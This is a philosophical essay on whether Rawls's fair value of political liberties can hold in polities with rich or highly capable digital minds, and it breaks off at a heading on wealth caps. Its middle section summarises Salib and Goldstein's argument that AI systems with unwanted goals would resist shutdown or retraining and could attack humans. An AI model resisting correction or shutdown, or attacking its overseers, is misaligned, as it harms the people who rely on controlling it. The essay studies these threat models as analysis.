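# The fair value of political liberties between humans and digital minds of unequal wealth and ability

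## Equal political rights and their fair value

The American philosopher John Rawls (1921–2002) held that a just society must secure the fair value of the political liberties, meaning that these rights must be of roughly equal use to citizens whatever their economic or social position. The political liberties are the rights to vote, stand for office, speak and organise, by which people share in governing themselves. Even if a state grants them to every adult on the same terms, some adults will get far more use out of them than others, because campaigning, keeping informed and getting a hearing all take time and money.

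Rawls had human citizens in mind, whose talents differ, but not by factors of a thousand. Philosophers have begun to discuss polities that also contain digital minds, meaning AI systems or emulated brains (software that reproduces the workings of a brain) that have or may have interests or agency of their own. Some could be much richer or much more capable than any human. Whether Rawls's requirement could still be upheld in such a polity depends a good deal on what it demands.

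### A liberty and its worth

Radical democrats and socialists had long complained that liberal rights are merely formal, since wealthy people steer legislation even though everyone holds the same rights. Rawls replied in his 1981 lecture *The Basic Liberties and Their Priority* by distinguishing a liberty from its worth. A basic liberty is a set of legal rights and duties that entitle people to do certain things and forbid others to interfere. Under this definition, poverty and ignorance reduce the worth of a person's liberty, meaning how useful it is to that person, but not the liberty itself. Rawls admits that this distinction is only a definition and settles nothing by itself.

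Rawls lets the worth of most liberties vary between rich and poor. Under his difference principle, inequalities of income and wealth are just only if the worst-off end up with more than they would under any alternative. Where that principle is met, a poor person's freedom of worship or movement is still worth less than a rich person's, but the poor person would have even less to use it with under any other arrangement. Rawls counts this as compensation.

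The political liberties are the only ones whose worth Rawls requires to be "approximately equal, or at least sufficiently equal" for all citizens, so that everyone has a fair opportunity to hold public office and to influence political decisions. One reason he treats them differently is that the political process has limited space. One family's pilgrimage doesn't stop its neighbours from worshipping, but a legislature can debate only so many bills, and a minister can see only so many visitors in a week, so people with greater means can combine and crowd the rest out.

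Rawls did consider guaranteeing the worth of every liberty, and thought that each way of doing it failed. Equal shares of all income and wealth would throw away the gains from efficient organisation. A fixed bundle of goods for each citizen would add nothing to the difference principle, which already puts as much as possible into the hands of the worst-off. A subsidy matched to what people care about most would oblige the state to spend more on believers who must build cathedrals than on believers whose faith asks little of them, and he expected that to end in religious conflict. (The same reasoning would presumably tell against giving a digital mind a larger allowance because its projects cost more.)

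### The test

Formal political equality requires that each elector has one vote, that constituencies are equal in size so that each vote weighs about the same, and that people are eligible for office on reasonable terms. Rawls (1999) gives a test for the fair value of these rights in section 36 of *A Theory of Justice* (revised edition, first published in 1971). Ideally, "those similarly endowed and motivated should have roughly the same chance" of reaching political office, whatever class they come from. His last restatement of the theory, thirty years after the first edition, refers to citizens "similarly gifted and motivated" and extends the test to influence over government policy as well as office. Queralt and González-Ricoy use this later wording in *The ballot and the wallet* (2020). It is more useful because most people who want to affect politics never run for office.

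Suppose two sisters, Ruth and Ellen, are equally clever and determined, and equally opposed to a plan to close their town's hospital. Ruth owns a building firm worth $20 million, and Ellen works nights in a warehouse. Each has one vote and the same legal right to speak, organise and stand for the council. Ruth commissions a survey of patients, buys the back page of the local paper for six weeks, and has lunch with a councillor whose last campaign she helped to pay for. When a seat falls vacant, she takes four months off to run for it. Ellen writes a letter to the editor and goes to the one public meeting that does not clash with her shift. Nobody has infringed Ellen's rights, so the sisters' formal political liberties are equal. By Rawls's test, however, those liberties do not have equal fair value, because the sisters match in talent and drive, and the whole difference in their political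 influence comes from money.

If Ellen did not care about the hospital, or if Ruth were a much better speaker, the test would permit a gap in their influence, because it compares only people of similar gifts and motivation. Queralt and González-Ricoy stress that the guarantee does not require identical influence. It is harder to say what this allowance for talent would imply for a mind far abler than any human. Rawls thinks that in a well-governed state only a small fraction of people might give much time to politics, but that this fraction should come more or less equally from all parts of society.

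Rawls argues that people with greater private means use them to control the course of public debate, which gives them more influence over legislation. In time they come to dominate decisions on the questions where they agree, which are mostly those that affect their own advantages. He thinks universal suffrage is too weak to counter this, because when private contributions pay for parties and elections, measures that would correct the imbalance seldom reach the public forum. He presents this account as political sociology, not as part of his theory of justice, and its truth depends on evidence.

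In Rawls's later writing, the guarantee of fair value belongs to the first of his two principles of justice, which takes priority over the principle governing income and opportunity. A society therefore may not give up the fair value of political rights in exchange for faster growth or higher incomes, even for the poor. Queralt and González-Ricoy read Rawls's 1971 book as protecting all the basic liberties only formally, with the guarantee added afterwards. They are right about the wording of the first principle, but section 36 of the book already calls for steps to preserve fair value, and Rawls said that the idea was there all along, though underdeveloped and easy to miss.

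Rawls gives no figure for how equal "sufficiently equal" is. He thought we might lack both the historical experience and the theory to say how best to secure fair value, and that societies would have to proceed by trial and error. His broad guidelines are to keep property widely spread, keep parties independent of large concentrations of private power, and have the public bear much of the cost of politics. The philosopher Niko Kolodny, whom Queralt and González-Ricoy quote, calls the guarantee "one of the darkest corners" of Rawls's account. Anyone who applies the guarantee to new kinds of member faces the same vagueness.

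### Digital minds and their disputed standing

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, list ways digital minds might differ from humans. Given the hardware, a digital mind could copy itself exactly and quickly, so population growth that takes humans centuries might take only part of one lifetime. Computer clocks run millions of times faster than neurons fire, so Shulman and Bostrom expect that a humanlike digital mind could think at least thousands of times faster than a person. It would probably also cost much less to keep at a given standard of living. Shulman and Bostrom also note that it may be unclear whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the original, which would be a problem for any rule that counts people.

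People disagree about whether any AI system has, or could have, moral standing, and most of the dispute is about sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Some philosophers urge precaution because systems that might be sentient might also suffer. The neuroscientist Anil Seth and others hold that consciousness depends on biological mechanisms and that computation alone will not produce it. In *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, Ward (2025) proposed agency, theory of mind and self-awareness as necessary conditions for AI personhood, and found the evidence on whether the language models of the time met them inconclusive. A Google DeepMind paper, *Artificial Minds, Human Disagreement* (2026), warns that disagreement over AI consciousness could be deep and hard to resolve, and could have political effects.

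In *Artificial Persons* (July 2026), Howells-Whitaker and Lazar try to avoid this dispute. They start from Rawls's *Political Liberalism*, where full and equal membership of society rests on two moral powers. One is the capacity for a sense of justice, which is the ability to understand and apply fair terms of cooperation and to be moved to act on them. The other is the capacity for a conception of the good, which is the ability to form, revise and rationally pursue an idea of a worthwhile life. Neither definition mentions sentience. An obvious objection is that the definitions assume it implicitly, since nobody can desire to act justly without feeling something. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reply that this is true on some theories of desire but not on others, such as the theory that to desire a thing is just to be disposed to bring it about. They add that Rawls designed his conception of the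 person so that citizens could accept it without choosing among such theories. They then examine each power in turn. For instance, they argue that understanding and applying principles of justice takes a working grasp of them and sound judgement about cases, and they find nothing in Rawls that requires any particular experience as well.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar's conclusion is conditional. They do not believe that any current system has the two moral powers, or that the powers will emerge by themselves as models improve. Someone would have to design for them, and the system would need lasting memory and stable commitments. Nor do they endorse equal treatment. AI persons would differ from humans in what makes them the same individual over time, what keeps them in existence and why they cooperate, so Howells-Whitaker and Lazar tentatively favour recognising such persons while rethinking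 what members of a mixed polity owe one another. They allow that one could instead add a sentience requirement, give up Rawls's conception of the person (a response that Lazar himself once defended), or extend human rights unchanged. A critic who thinks that suffering is what matters morally will probably give up Rawls's conception. But anyone who keeps it as he wrote it has to explain why a digital mind with both powers would not be a citizen, since Rawls promises citizens the fair value of their political liberties.

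Democratic theorists ask who belongs to the demos, the set of members entitled to take part in a polity's collective decisions. They mostly defend one of two principles.

The all-affected principle holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. If "interests" is understood loosely, the principle includes too much, because a goal-directed AI system has interests in a thin sense, and so does a virus. Restricting the principle to conscious beings excludes viruses and, on most views, present AI systems, but includes many animals.

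Under the all-subjected principle, everyone bound by the laws is entitled to a say in making them. If having legal personality is enough to count as bound, a legislature could add digital minds to the demos by statute whenever it liked. If being bound also requires the ability to obey the law and recognise its authority as legitimate, digital minds would need moral judgement, a capacity close to Rawls's sense of justice.

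Under Howells-Whitaker and Lazar's argument, a mind that reasons well about justice but feels nothing would therefore count as a full member, but it would have no claim at all under an all-affected principle limited to conscious beings. One could also require both moral agency and interests that deserve concern, which would exclude this mind as well as one that can suffer but cannot make moral judgments.

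### Three cases and an invented polity

Nobody has to settle these disputes before asking about fair value, provided it is clear which of three situations is in question.

Digital minds might be full members of the political community, with votes. Under Rawls's test, a human and a digital mind of similar gifts and motivation should then have about the same chance of political influence, and the guarantee of fair value would protect a poor digital mind against rich humans as much as a poor human against rich digital minds.

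Digital minds might instead own property without being members of the demos. Such a mind could hold assets, make contracts and sue, as a corporation can, but it could not vote and would have no claim of its own to the fair value of the political liberties. The human members would keep their claim, and money from outside the demos can crowd a limited political space just as money from inside can.

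Digital minds might instead be instruments of human owners, as AI systems are today. People and companies own these systems and whatever they earn. *The Stakes of AI Moral Status*, a LessWrong post, notes that Idaho and Utah already have laws that rule out legal personhood for AI, and treats that legal question as separate from moral status. Ehrett (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, writes that the American tradition historically kept personhood rights such as freedom of speech for human beings, though he sees signs that some form of recognition for AI may come. While the systems remain instruments, the inequality that matters for fair value lies between humans, as it did for Ruth and Ellen, except that the richer sister now has much stronger tools.

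An invented polity makes the differences easier to see. It has 1,000,000 humans with $100,000 each and 100 digital minds with $1 billion each, so each group holds $100 billion. If the digital minds are members, they make up 0.01% of the membership and own half the wealth. If they are instruments, their $100 billion belongs to their owners, and the result depends entirely on how widely people share that ownership. The example is not a forecast, and it leaves out the inequality among humans that any real country would have. It also specifies only wealth, so the digital minds may or may not be cleverer than the humans.

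| Case | Members of the demos | Who holds the $200 billion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Digital minds as full members | 1,000,100 | 100 digital members hold half |
| Digital minds as owners without membership | 1,000,000 | Members hold half, 100 non-members the other half |
| Instruments, with 100 human owners | 1,000,000 | 100 human members hold just over half |
| Instruments, owned by all humans in equal shares | 1,000,000 | Every member holds $200,000 |

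As full members, the digital minds would cast 100 votes out of 1,000,100, enough to decide an election only if it were almost tied. But if everyone in the polity put 1% of their wealth into politics in some year, a human would spend $1,000 and a digital mind $10 million. Each group would spend $1 billion in total, but only 100 digital minds would have to agree on how to spend theirs together, compared with a million humans.

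## Why fair value is guaranteed and whether the reasons extend to digital minds

Rawls never set out his case for the guarantee in one place. Edmundson's *What is the Argument for the Fair Value of Political Liberty?* (2020) reconstructs it by comparing Rawls's theory with a rival that differs only in lacking the guarantee. Much of what Rawls says in favour of equal liberties supports both theories, so an argument for fair value has to show what goes wrong in a society where everyone can vote and speak freely, and the poor are as well off as they can be, but the rich still have far more say.

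Rawls guarantees the fair value of the political liberties because political life has limited room, just laws depend on a fair process, equal standing supports self-respect, and domination by the rich breeds instability. He does not argue that politics is the best thing a person can do with a life, and he expects most citizens of a large modern state to care about it less than about their other liberties. A digital mind would therefore not lose its claim merely by finding politics dull. Neither Rawls nor the critics discussed here were writing about digital minds, so what each reason implies for them is inference.

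### Limited room

Spelled out, Rawls's point about the limited space of politics has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Political influence passes through institutions with limited room, since there are only so many seats, hearings and debates.
2. People with greater means can combine to fill that room, and others lose whatever they take.
3. Even a just distribution of income may leave gaps in wealth wide enough for this to happen.
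4. So equal rights and a just distribution of income do not secure everyone a fair opportunity to influence political decisions, and justice requires a further guarantee.

The third premise holds because the difference principle concerns only how much the poorest have. A reform that gave each warehouse worker another dollar a year and each billionaire another million would satisfy the principle, so long as no alternative did better for the workers. *Equal Political Liberties* (Freiman, 2012) supports the second premise by describing political influence as a positional good, meaning that the value of one person's share depends on how much others have. For example, my vote counts for less if my neighbour has two.

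Suppose the legislature of the example polity hears 200 witnesses a year, and the digital minds are members of the polity. If it chose witnesses in proportion to numbers, the 100 digital minds could together expect one slot every fifty years. If it allocated slots in proportion to money spent, and everyone spent the same fraction of their wealth, the digital minds would fill 100 of the 200 slots every year. Doubling the number of hearings would not change their share of the slots.

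Political influence is scarce partly because human attention is limited. Fast digital assistants might ease that limit by reading a million submissions overnight, which would let more participants be heard. But it would not let more of them get their way, because a town either closes its hospital or keeps it, and only one candidate wins each seat.

This argument assumes nothing about anyone's feelings, and it protects humans from richer digital minds more directly than the other arguments do. It works whether those minds are members, outside owners or the tools of a few humans, because their means are what crowd others out. It does less for a poor digital mind, because its premises explain how people get crowded out but don't establish who is entitled to a share of the room. A digital mind therefore needs a separate argument for membership before it can complain.

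Rawls was trying to answer a question that he credits to the philosopher Norman Daniels, who raised it in his 1975 essay *Equal Liberty and Unequal Worth of Liberty*. If people insist on equal liberties because of what they can do with them, they seem to have the same reason to insist that every liberty be worth the same to everyone. A large part of Rawls's answer is that political life has limited room. Queralt and González-Ricoy add that a rich citizen's political influence grows when a poor citizen's shrinks, though they claim only that political power is more competitive than most other goods. That qualification seems right, since preachers and advertisers also compete for attention.

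Davenport (1996) argues in *A Critique of Rawls's Arguments for the Lexical Priority of Liberties* that the answer still concedes too much, because the fair-value clause would require comparatively little reform to empower the poor, and the difference principle may not stop the gaps in the worth of the other liberties from widening. Edmundson (2014), in *Fair Value of Political Liberty and Ownership of the Means of Production*, finds the same clause so demanding that only public ownership of major industry could satisfy it. They can disagree this much because Rawls never said how close to equal the value of the political liberties must be.

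### What equal influence might cost

Freiman accepts that political influence should be roughly equal but doubts that narrowing the gap in wealth would achieve this. People need both the means and a motive to capture political power for private gain, and he argues that limits on wealth reduce the means but strengthen the motive. If the state taxed away nearly all of Ruth's next profit, spending an afternoon lobbying her councillor for a subsidy would become more attractive than spending it trying to win another contract. By the same reasoning, a digital mind that had reached a legal ceiling on its assets would have little to spend further income on except political influence.

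Freiman thinks social science has to settle whether limits on wealth will fail, and he sets aside campaign finance rules and the regulation of lobbying. So his worry concerns one way of securing fair value and doesn't challenge the reasons for wanting it.

He also argues that the problem cannot arise in Rawls's ideally just society, because reasonable citizens would not use their wealth to subvert fair terms. I don't think this follows. Rawls says that the wealthy can come to control elections without bribery or dishonesty, and that "shared political convictions and aims suffice." A hundred rich people who agree about taxation and each pay to promote their sincere views can crowd out everyone else. If 100 digital minds had similar training, their sincere convictions might well be more alike than those of 100 human billionaires.

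Equal influence may also cost the poor money. If a yearly levy of 5% on the digital minds' $100 billion paid each human in the example polity $5,000, and a strict limit on ownership drove a fifth of that wealth abroad, the payment would fall to $4,000. Rawls would accept the loss because he ranks fair value above income. Freiman notes that we have some reason to favour the arrangement that makes the poorest better off and some reason to favour the one that gives them fair political influence, and he leaves the conflict unresolved.

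The conflict would be sharper if digital minds made a society much richer. Rawls argues that people choosing principles for their society would avoid any they might later find unbearable. Queralt and González-Ricoy reply that being denied the vote may be unbearable, as the suffragettes showed, but that some people might reasonably accept less influence in return for a higher income. Perhaps few people would make that trade for an extra $1,000 a year, but many probably would for an extra $100,000.

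### Just laws and the other liberties

Rawls also holds that the guarantee is "essential in order to establish just legislation." He wants the political process to represent everyone fairly, as his original position does. In that thought experiment, people choose principles for their society without knowing what place they will have in it. Laws settle how far everyone's other liberties extend and how income is shared, so any group that controls the political process can shape both to its own advantage. Edmundson calls the tendency of wealth to turn into political advantage "the fact of domination". He also cites Rawls's later view that the political liberties would deserve their priority even if they were largely a means of protecting the other liberties.

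Queralt and González-Ricoy are not persuaded, because citizens with perfectly equal influence can still vote to cancel a minority's rights. Whether equal influence leads to better laws is an empirical question that philosophers cannot settle. In a large country, one vote almost never changes the outcome, so political liberties may do nothing for the individual who holds them even if they improve government overall. In *Political Liberty: Who Needs It?*, Brennan (2012) similarly asks whether these liberties are valuable to the people who have them, whatever their value to society as a whole.

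I think Brennan's question has a reasonable answer. Ellen gains nothing measurable from her own vote, but she could lose a lot if the council can safely ignore everyone who works nights. Rawls's guarantee compares people across social classes, and how much influence a class has can help or harm it even if no single member's vote matters. The objection about unjust majorities is harder to answer, because equal influence at most makes unjust laws less likely.

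Of the four arguments, this one extends most easily to digital minds that are poor or owned, because it assumes only that they have interests the law can damage. A legislature could decide whether an owner may switch off a digital mind, copy it without its agreement or keep everything it earns. The owner would have money to spend on influencing those laws, while the mind would have none. But the argument may not justify giving the mind a vote. If a human guardian or a strict constitution protected its interests just as well, the argument would no longer support giving it influence of its own.

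This argument is risky for humans to rely on alone when digital minds are very able. Queralt and González-Ricoy note that Rawls thought John Stuart Mill's proposal of extra votes for the better educated "may be perfectly just" if the extra votes improved the whole scheme of basic liberties. If digital minds reliably made better laws, the same reasoning would favour giving them more influence than humans. Humans who object to that will need a reason for equality that does not depend on results.

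### Self-respect

Self-respect, for Rawls, combines confidence that one is a full member of society with a secure sense that one's way of life is worth pursuing. People without it may find nothing worth doing. He connects it with the political liberties in *A Theory of Justice*, and later admits in a footnote that he should have mentioned their fair value there. Krishnamurthy (2013), in *Completing Rawls's Arguments for Equal Political Liberty and its Fair Value*, supplies steps that he left out:

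1. Citizens are equals because each has the two moral powers (a sense of justice and the capacity to form and pursue a conception of the good) to the minimum degree that full cooperation requires.
2. Without secure self-respect, they would lack the motivation to develop and use those powers.
3. Self-respect depends on whether other people and public institutions treat one's use of the powers as equally valuable.
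4. If a society gives some people's views on justice less weight when it could easily do otherwise, it marks those views as less valuable.
5. So people who did not know which group they would belong to would insist on equal political liberty.

Her main example is a racial minority without the vote. To extend the argument to fair value, she adds a point about outcomes, which Queralt and González-Ricoy quote: where the rich control legislation, they can disregard the interests of the poor, and this undermines the poor's self-respect.

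Rawls claims that only the political liberties deserve a guarantee of fair value. Steven Wall, whose criticisms Queralt and González-Ricoy discuss, suggests that equal civil liberties and a fair share of wealth might be enough for self-respect. Krishnamurthy disagrees. She holds that citizens need equal political liberty and its fair value for a secure sense of self-respect, but says she is not defending Rawls's claim that the guarantee should be limited to the political liberties.

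Queralt and González-Ricoy do defend that claim. They argue that when economic inequalities are just, a state that lets the rich travel more than the poor stays neutral between their ways of life. But if it lets the rich have more influence over the state itself, it takes a side and publicly gives the rich a reason to stop explaining themselves. If Ruth and Ellen had equal influence over the hospital, Ruth would need to persuade Ellen, but now she can get her way without speaking to Ellen.

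Wall and Brennan object that this harm depends on what people happen to believe. If nobody saw unequal influence as an insult, nobody would lose self-respect over it. Queralt and González-Ricoy reply that some of the harm lies in the power itself. Political power reaches into almost every part of life, overrides the rules of families and workplaces, has lawful force behind it, and is very hard to escape. People who hold such power over others because they are richer have reason not to treat them as equals, whatever anyone believes. I find this reply convincing, but it relies mostly on subordination and very little on self-respect.

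If the argument concerns how people actually feel, it may not even protect humans. Nobody feels humiliated by a calculator, and people might come to regard rich digital minds as impersonal forces, like the weather. A developer could also train a system to be untroubled by having no influence, and on this view the system would then have no complaint. Owners would have a strong incentive to do this. And if contentment were all that mattered, the state could meet its obligations to Ellen by persuading her to be content.

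A better version of the argument concerns what institutions give people reason to think about one another. It protects humans whether or not unequal treatment upsets them. It also covers any digital mind with the two moral powers, including one that feels nothing but that Howells-Whitaker and Lazar would recognise as a person. An owned mind with those powers would have the strongest complaint, since the law would publicly rank it as property. Krishnamurthy allows that withholding the vote need not undermine the self-respect of someone who lacks the two powers to the required degree, so this version does not protect a digital mind that can suffer but cannot make moral judgments.

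### Stability

Rawls argues that everyone benefits when citizens know they can rely on one another to act justly. This confidence takes a long time to build and is easy to destroy, and the alternative is to keep order with severe penalties, which themselves endanger liberty. The fair value of political rights helps sustain this confidence by showing that institutions are concerned with everyone's good. Where people see no sign that the system is fair, they tend to become "resentful, cynical, and apathetic", and he thinks corruption then grows beyond control.

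He also argues that taking part in politics trains the sense of justice, because participants have to defend proposals to other people on terms those people can accept. Wall replies that families and workplaces may train it just as well. Queralt and González-Ricoy add that even if some political influence is essential to a sense of justice, it does not follow that the influence has to be equal. They cite Harry Brighouse's suggestion that people might develop a better sense of justice by experiencing or observing mild injustice.

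The argument from stability depends more on human psychology than the others do. Because humans resent being shut out, it gives a good reason to protect them from domination by richer digital minds. But a digital mind that would obey the law however it was treated could be denied any influence without making society less stable. A powerful one that resented its exclusion would have a much stronger case, because it could do more damage. Granting it influence for that reason looks more like giving in to a threat than like justice, and Rawls wanted citizens to support their institutions because they affirm them.

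Rawls also compares a just society to an orchestra. Musicians with the same natural talents still need one another because each has time to master only one instrument, and citizens can likewise share in what others achieve. The comparison depends on human limits, since a digital mind that could copy itself might play every part, and it would then need its fellow citizens much less than they need one another.

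### Equal standing without self-respect

In *Rule Over None*, a pair of essays published in 2014, Niko Kolodny argues that people have a claim not to stand beneath others in a social hierarchy. This foundation doesn't depend on self-respect or better laws. Laws carry final authority and the state enforces them, so a person who has much more opportunity than others to influence them stands above those others. If everyone has equal opportunity for influence, people still have to obey laws they dislike, but no one is subject to the will of a superior. On this account, Ruth's influence over the hospital is wrong because it puts her above Ellen, even if Ellen doesn't mind and the council makes a good decision.

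Critics can ask why a relation of superior to inferior is so bad if it makes nobody's life go worse, and anyone who does not already care about social equality may find no answer. For those who do care, the argument applies to digital minds with little adjustment. A superior must have a will to impose, which is why a storm that flattens a town is not one. If a rich digital mind has purposes of its own and can buy the laws it wants, it is the superior of the humans who live under those laws, whether or not it is conscious. If it is only an instrument, its owner is their superior.

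An owned digital mind with a will of its own would plainly be an inferior, even if it were trained to be content. The strength of any digital mind's complaint about political subordination would also depend on whether it could leave. Emigrating is hard for humans, and those who do it end up under another government. A digital mind might move to a server abroad in minutes, unless the state or an owner controlled its hardware. A rich one could probably arrange to leave, but an owned one could not.

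## How digital minds could hold great wealth, and limits on ownership

Under present law, AI systems own nothing, so if a trading program makes $40 million in a year, the money goes to the company that owns it and to that company's shareholders. AI systems can't make binding contracts either. As Salib and Goldstein point out in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), anyone who makes a deal with an AI system may refuse to pay, and if they do pay, the system's owner may take the money.

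A digital mind could therefore become rich in its own right only if lawmakers gave it economic rights or somebody used company law to work around the lack of them. Legal scholars have described both routes.

### Rights to contract, own and sue

Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, propose that AI systems at least as capable as humans should be able to make contracts, hold property and sue people who wrongfully harm them. Corporations already have these rights. Their argument is based on human safety, so it doesn't depend on whether AI systems are conscious. They expect such systems to have some goals that their makers do not want. The owner of such a system will want to switch it off or retrain it, and the system will have reason to resist.

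They model the conflict as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does best by betraying the other, though both would be better off if neither did. In their example, humans and AIs get 3,000 each if they leave each other alone and 1,000 each if both attack. If only one side attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side therefore gets more by attacking, whatever the other does. A treaty would not help, because after a successful attack there would be no court left to enforce it.

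Ordinary contracts are small enough for a court to enforce. An AI might supply a vaccine design in return for computing time, and in the model each side gains 3 from each such bargain. After 1,667 bargains each side has gained 5,001, more than it could have gained by attacking at the start. Both sides therefore do better to keep trading, provided each expects the other to do the same.

Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, which means counting later gains for less than earlier ones, and say that including it would generally just mean more bargains are needed. But more bargains may not be enough. If each bargain is worth a fraction *d* of the one before it, an endless series of them is worth 3/(1 − *d*), which exceeds the 5,000 from attacking only when *d* is above 0.9994. An AI that valued each bargain 0.1% less than the last would prefer to attack, since even endless trade would be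 worth only 3,000 to it. The payoffs are only illustrative, but the argument clearly works only if AIs are patient.

The argument also depends on humans having something to sell. Salib and Goldstein think they might, even if AIs become better at every task. They imagine an AI that wants to discover prime numbers and is short of chips. It could maintain its servers more efficiently than people can, but directing repair robots would take chip time away from finding primes, so it hires people. If the AI were short of energy instead, the argument would fail, because people need energy to live and the AI would gain by taking it from them.

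Salib and Goldstein include property rights because a contract is worth little to an AI if a government or an owner can seize what it earns. They include the right to sue because, if people could freely destroy an AI, their offers to it would amount to threats. They would withhold rights to self-improvement and privacy, since humans might break their promises to an AI that was quickly or secretly becoming stronger. They would also withhold a right to reproduce, since copies could soon outnumber people and act together. They take no firm view on political rights. A later legislature might tax away the property of AIs that cannot vote, but governments rarely do this to foreign companies or resident non-citizens, because trade with them is worth too much.

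Some evidence links trade between people with peace. In a randomised trial that Salib and Goldstein cite, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks were more likely to vote for peace. But people who trade with one another can usually also hurt one another, and Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI able to defeat humanity with little effort or loss might have no reason to keep trading.

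Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing*, a companion essay, adds the economic argument that workers who keep what they earn work harder and choose more valuable jobs. One study it cites found that the abolition of serfdom raised Russia's industrial output by 39% to 86%. Serfs held back effort because they wanted other things, so the comparison holds only for AI systems with goals of their own. A system that wanted only to do its task well would not need wages.

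### Companies without human controllers

Lawmakers could give AI systems the right to own property whenever they liked. The legal scholar Lawrence Solum told Kaste (2026), a radio reporter, that the law could recognise AI systems as persons for limited purposes, so that they could sue, own shares and write cheques.

In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014), Shawn Bayern argued that American company law might already let software do much the same. The owners of a limited liability company (LLC) are its members, and an operating agreement sets out how it runs. His method has four steps:

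1. A person founds an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The operating agreement commits the company to do whatever a certain program decides.
3. The founder gives the company some money and resigns.
4. The company, which is a legal person, goes on owning property and signing contracts as the program directs.

The program controls a legal person without becoming one. But many LLC statutes dissolve a company that has had no members for a set time (90 days in one model act). Bayern treats this rule as a default that an operating agreement can override. Matthew Scherer replied in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018) that neither the wording nor the purpose of these statutes supports a company that runs indefinitely without members. A founder might try to avoid the dispute by setting up two companies that own each other, so that each always has a member.

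Lynn LoPucki's *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) accepted Bayern's argument and extended it to most kinds of company in most countries. LoPucki expected companies run by algorithms to do best in crime and terrorism, where having no human controller is the greatest advantage. Governments often do not know who controls the companies they register, and a company can avoid one country's rules by moving to another that wants its business. A court could still freeze the company's accounts, but only after someone had noticed the problem.

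Several US states have passed laws against AI personhood, starting with Idaho in 2022. According to *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026), the Idaho bill's sponsor, Tammy Nichols, warned colleagues about orangutans with legal rights and trees that own themselves, and the statute denies personhood to animals and "environmental elements" as well as to AI. North Dakota followed in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* describes all three measures as stopping government bodies from recognising AI as a legal person. By late June 2026, The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reported, Oklahoma's House had passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2, and bills were pending in Ohio, Tennessee, South Carolina, Washington and Missouri. Missouri's bill, *HB 1746*, would exclude AI systems from the definition of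 a person for all purposes of state law.

Idaho's wording, which *Idaho Legislation* reproduces, does not change existing companies' legal status or mention who may control a company. Bayern's method therefore seems to remain possible under it, because the legal person is the LLC. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would go further, since Kaste reports that it would bar AI systems from owning property and from serving as company officers or managers.

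*The Regulatory Review* objects that laws like these permanently close the question of AI personhood, but a later legislature could repeal them. It matters more for fair value that these laws don't limit the wealth AI systems produce. They leave it with the systems' owners, and a shareholder can buy as much political advertising with $1 billion as a machine can.

### From earnings to fortunes

If digital minds could own property, a few might grow rich very quickly. In *Debatable AI Persons*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel warns that AI systems could accumulate "enormous world-influencing wealth" if they were numerous, or if a few were skilled at lucrative work such as securities arbitrage (profiting from price differences between markets). A digital mind that started with $1 million and doubled it every year would have more than $1 billion after ten years.

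Low living costs would help even a digital mind with ordinary earnings. Suppose that a human and a digital mind each earn $60,000 a year after tax. The human spends $50,000 on living, and the digital mind spends $5,000 on hardware and electricity. If both invest the rest at 5%, after thirty years the human has about $660,000 and the digital mind about $3.7 million. Eventually the human dies and her children divide what is left, while the digital mind may carry on investing. Rawls relied on inheritance and gift taxes to break up concentrations of wealth that threaten fair value, but an owner that never dies leaves no estate to tax. (Companies don't die either, but their human shareholders do.)

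Competition could prevent most digital minds from becoming rich. Shulman and Bostrom expect that if people or companies keep producing digital minds as long as it is profitable, wages could fall towards the cost of running one, which might be too little for a human to live on. Great fortunes would then be more likely to come from scarce assets, such as land or chips, than from work. Salib and Goldstein would deny digital minds a right to reproduce, which might help existing ones get rich by limiting the number of rivals who could do the same work.

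### Why Rawls wanted property widely spread

Rawls later rejected what he called welfare-state capitalism, although many readers had taken *A Theory of Justice* as a defence of the welfare state. Under welfare-state capitalism, private owners hold the productive assets while the state keeps markets working and provides a safety net. Edmundson thinks Rawls rejected it mainly because of his concern for the fair value of the political liberties. It puts no upper limit on inequality of wealth, and even with a generous minimum income, people who do badly in the market come to look like dependants of those who do well.

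A society with rich digital minds might become an extreme version of this. Shulman and Bostrom consider a compromise in which humans keep 0.01% of all resources and the rest goes to digital minds that benefit far more from them. They suggest that humans might find this at least 90% as good as keeping everything, because digital minds could make the total much larger. The Windfall Trust essay describes a scenario in which AI systems consume half of all resources, and argues that humans would still come out ahead once AI rights had more than doubled the size of the economy. Both comparisons may be right about human living standards, but political influence is a positional good, so humans with 0.01% of the wealth could live very comfortably and have almost no influence.

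Rawls thought that two other systems could satisfy his principles. In a property-owning democracy, private people own businesses and other productive assets, but the law keeps ownership widely spread from the start, so the state has less need to redistribute income afterwards. Under liberal socialism, the public owns the major industries, while markets still set prices and citizens keep their votes and freedoms. Rawls thought the choice between them should depend on each country's history and traditions.

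Edmundson argues that Rawls should have chosen socialism, because anyone drafting a constitution would know about the fact of domination, the tendency of wealth to turn into political advantage. If the drafters left the ownership of major industry to later legislatures, they would hand the decision to bodies that rich owners influence. Edmundson sees the same weakness in spending limits and public funding of parties, since the rich can weaken such laws or gain influence over the judges who review them. He also thinks that public ownership is easier to check, because people can find out who owns the power stations but will argue endlessly about whether one owner has too much influence.

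Other readers of Rawls disagree. Samuel Freeman and Alan Thomas think fair value calls for property-owning democracy, and Martin O'Neill thinks several economic systems might secure it. Public ownership also carries a political risk, because ministers who control industries can reward supporters and deny resources to opponents.

### Wealth caps

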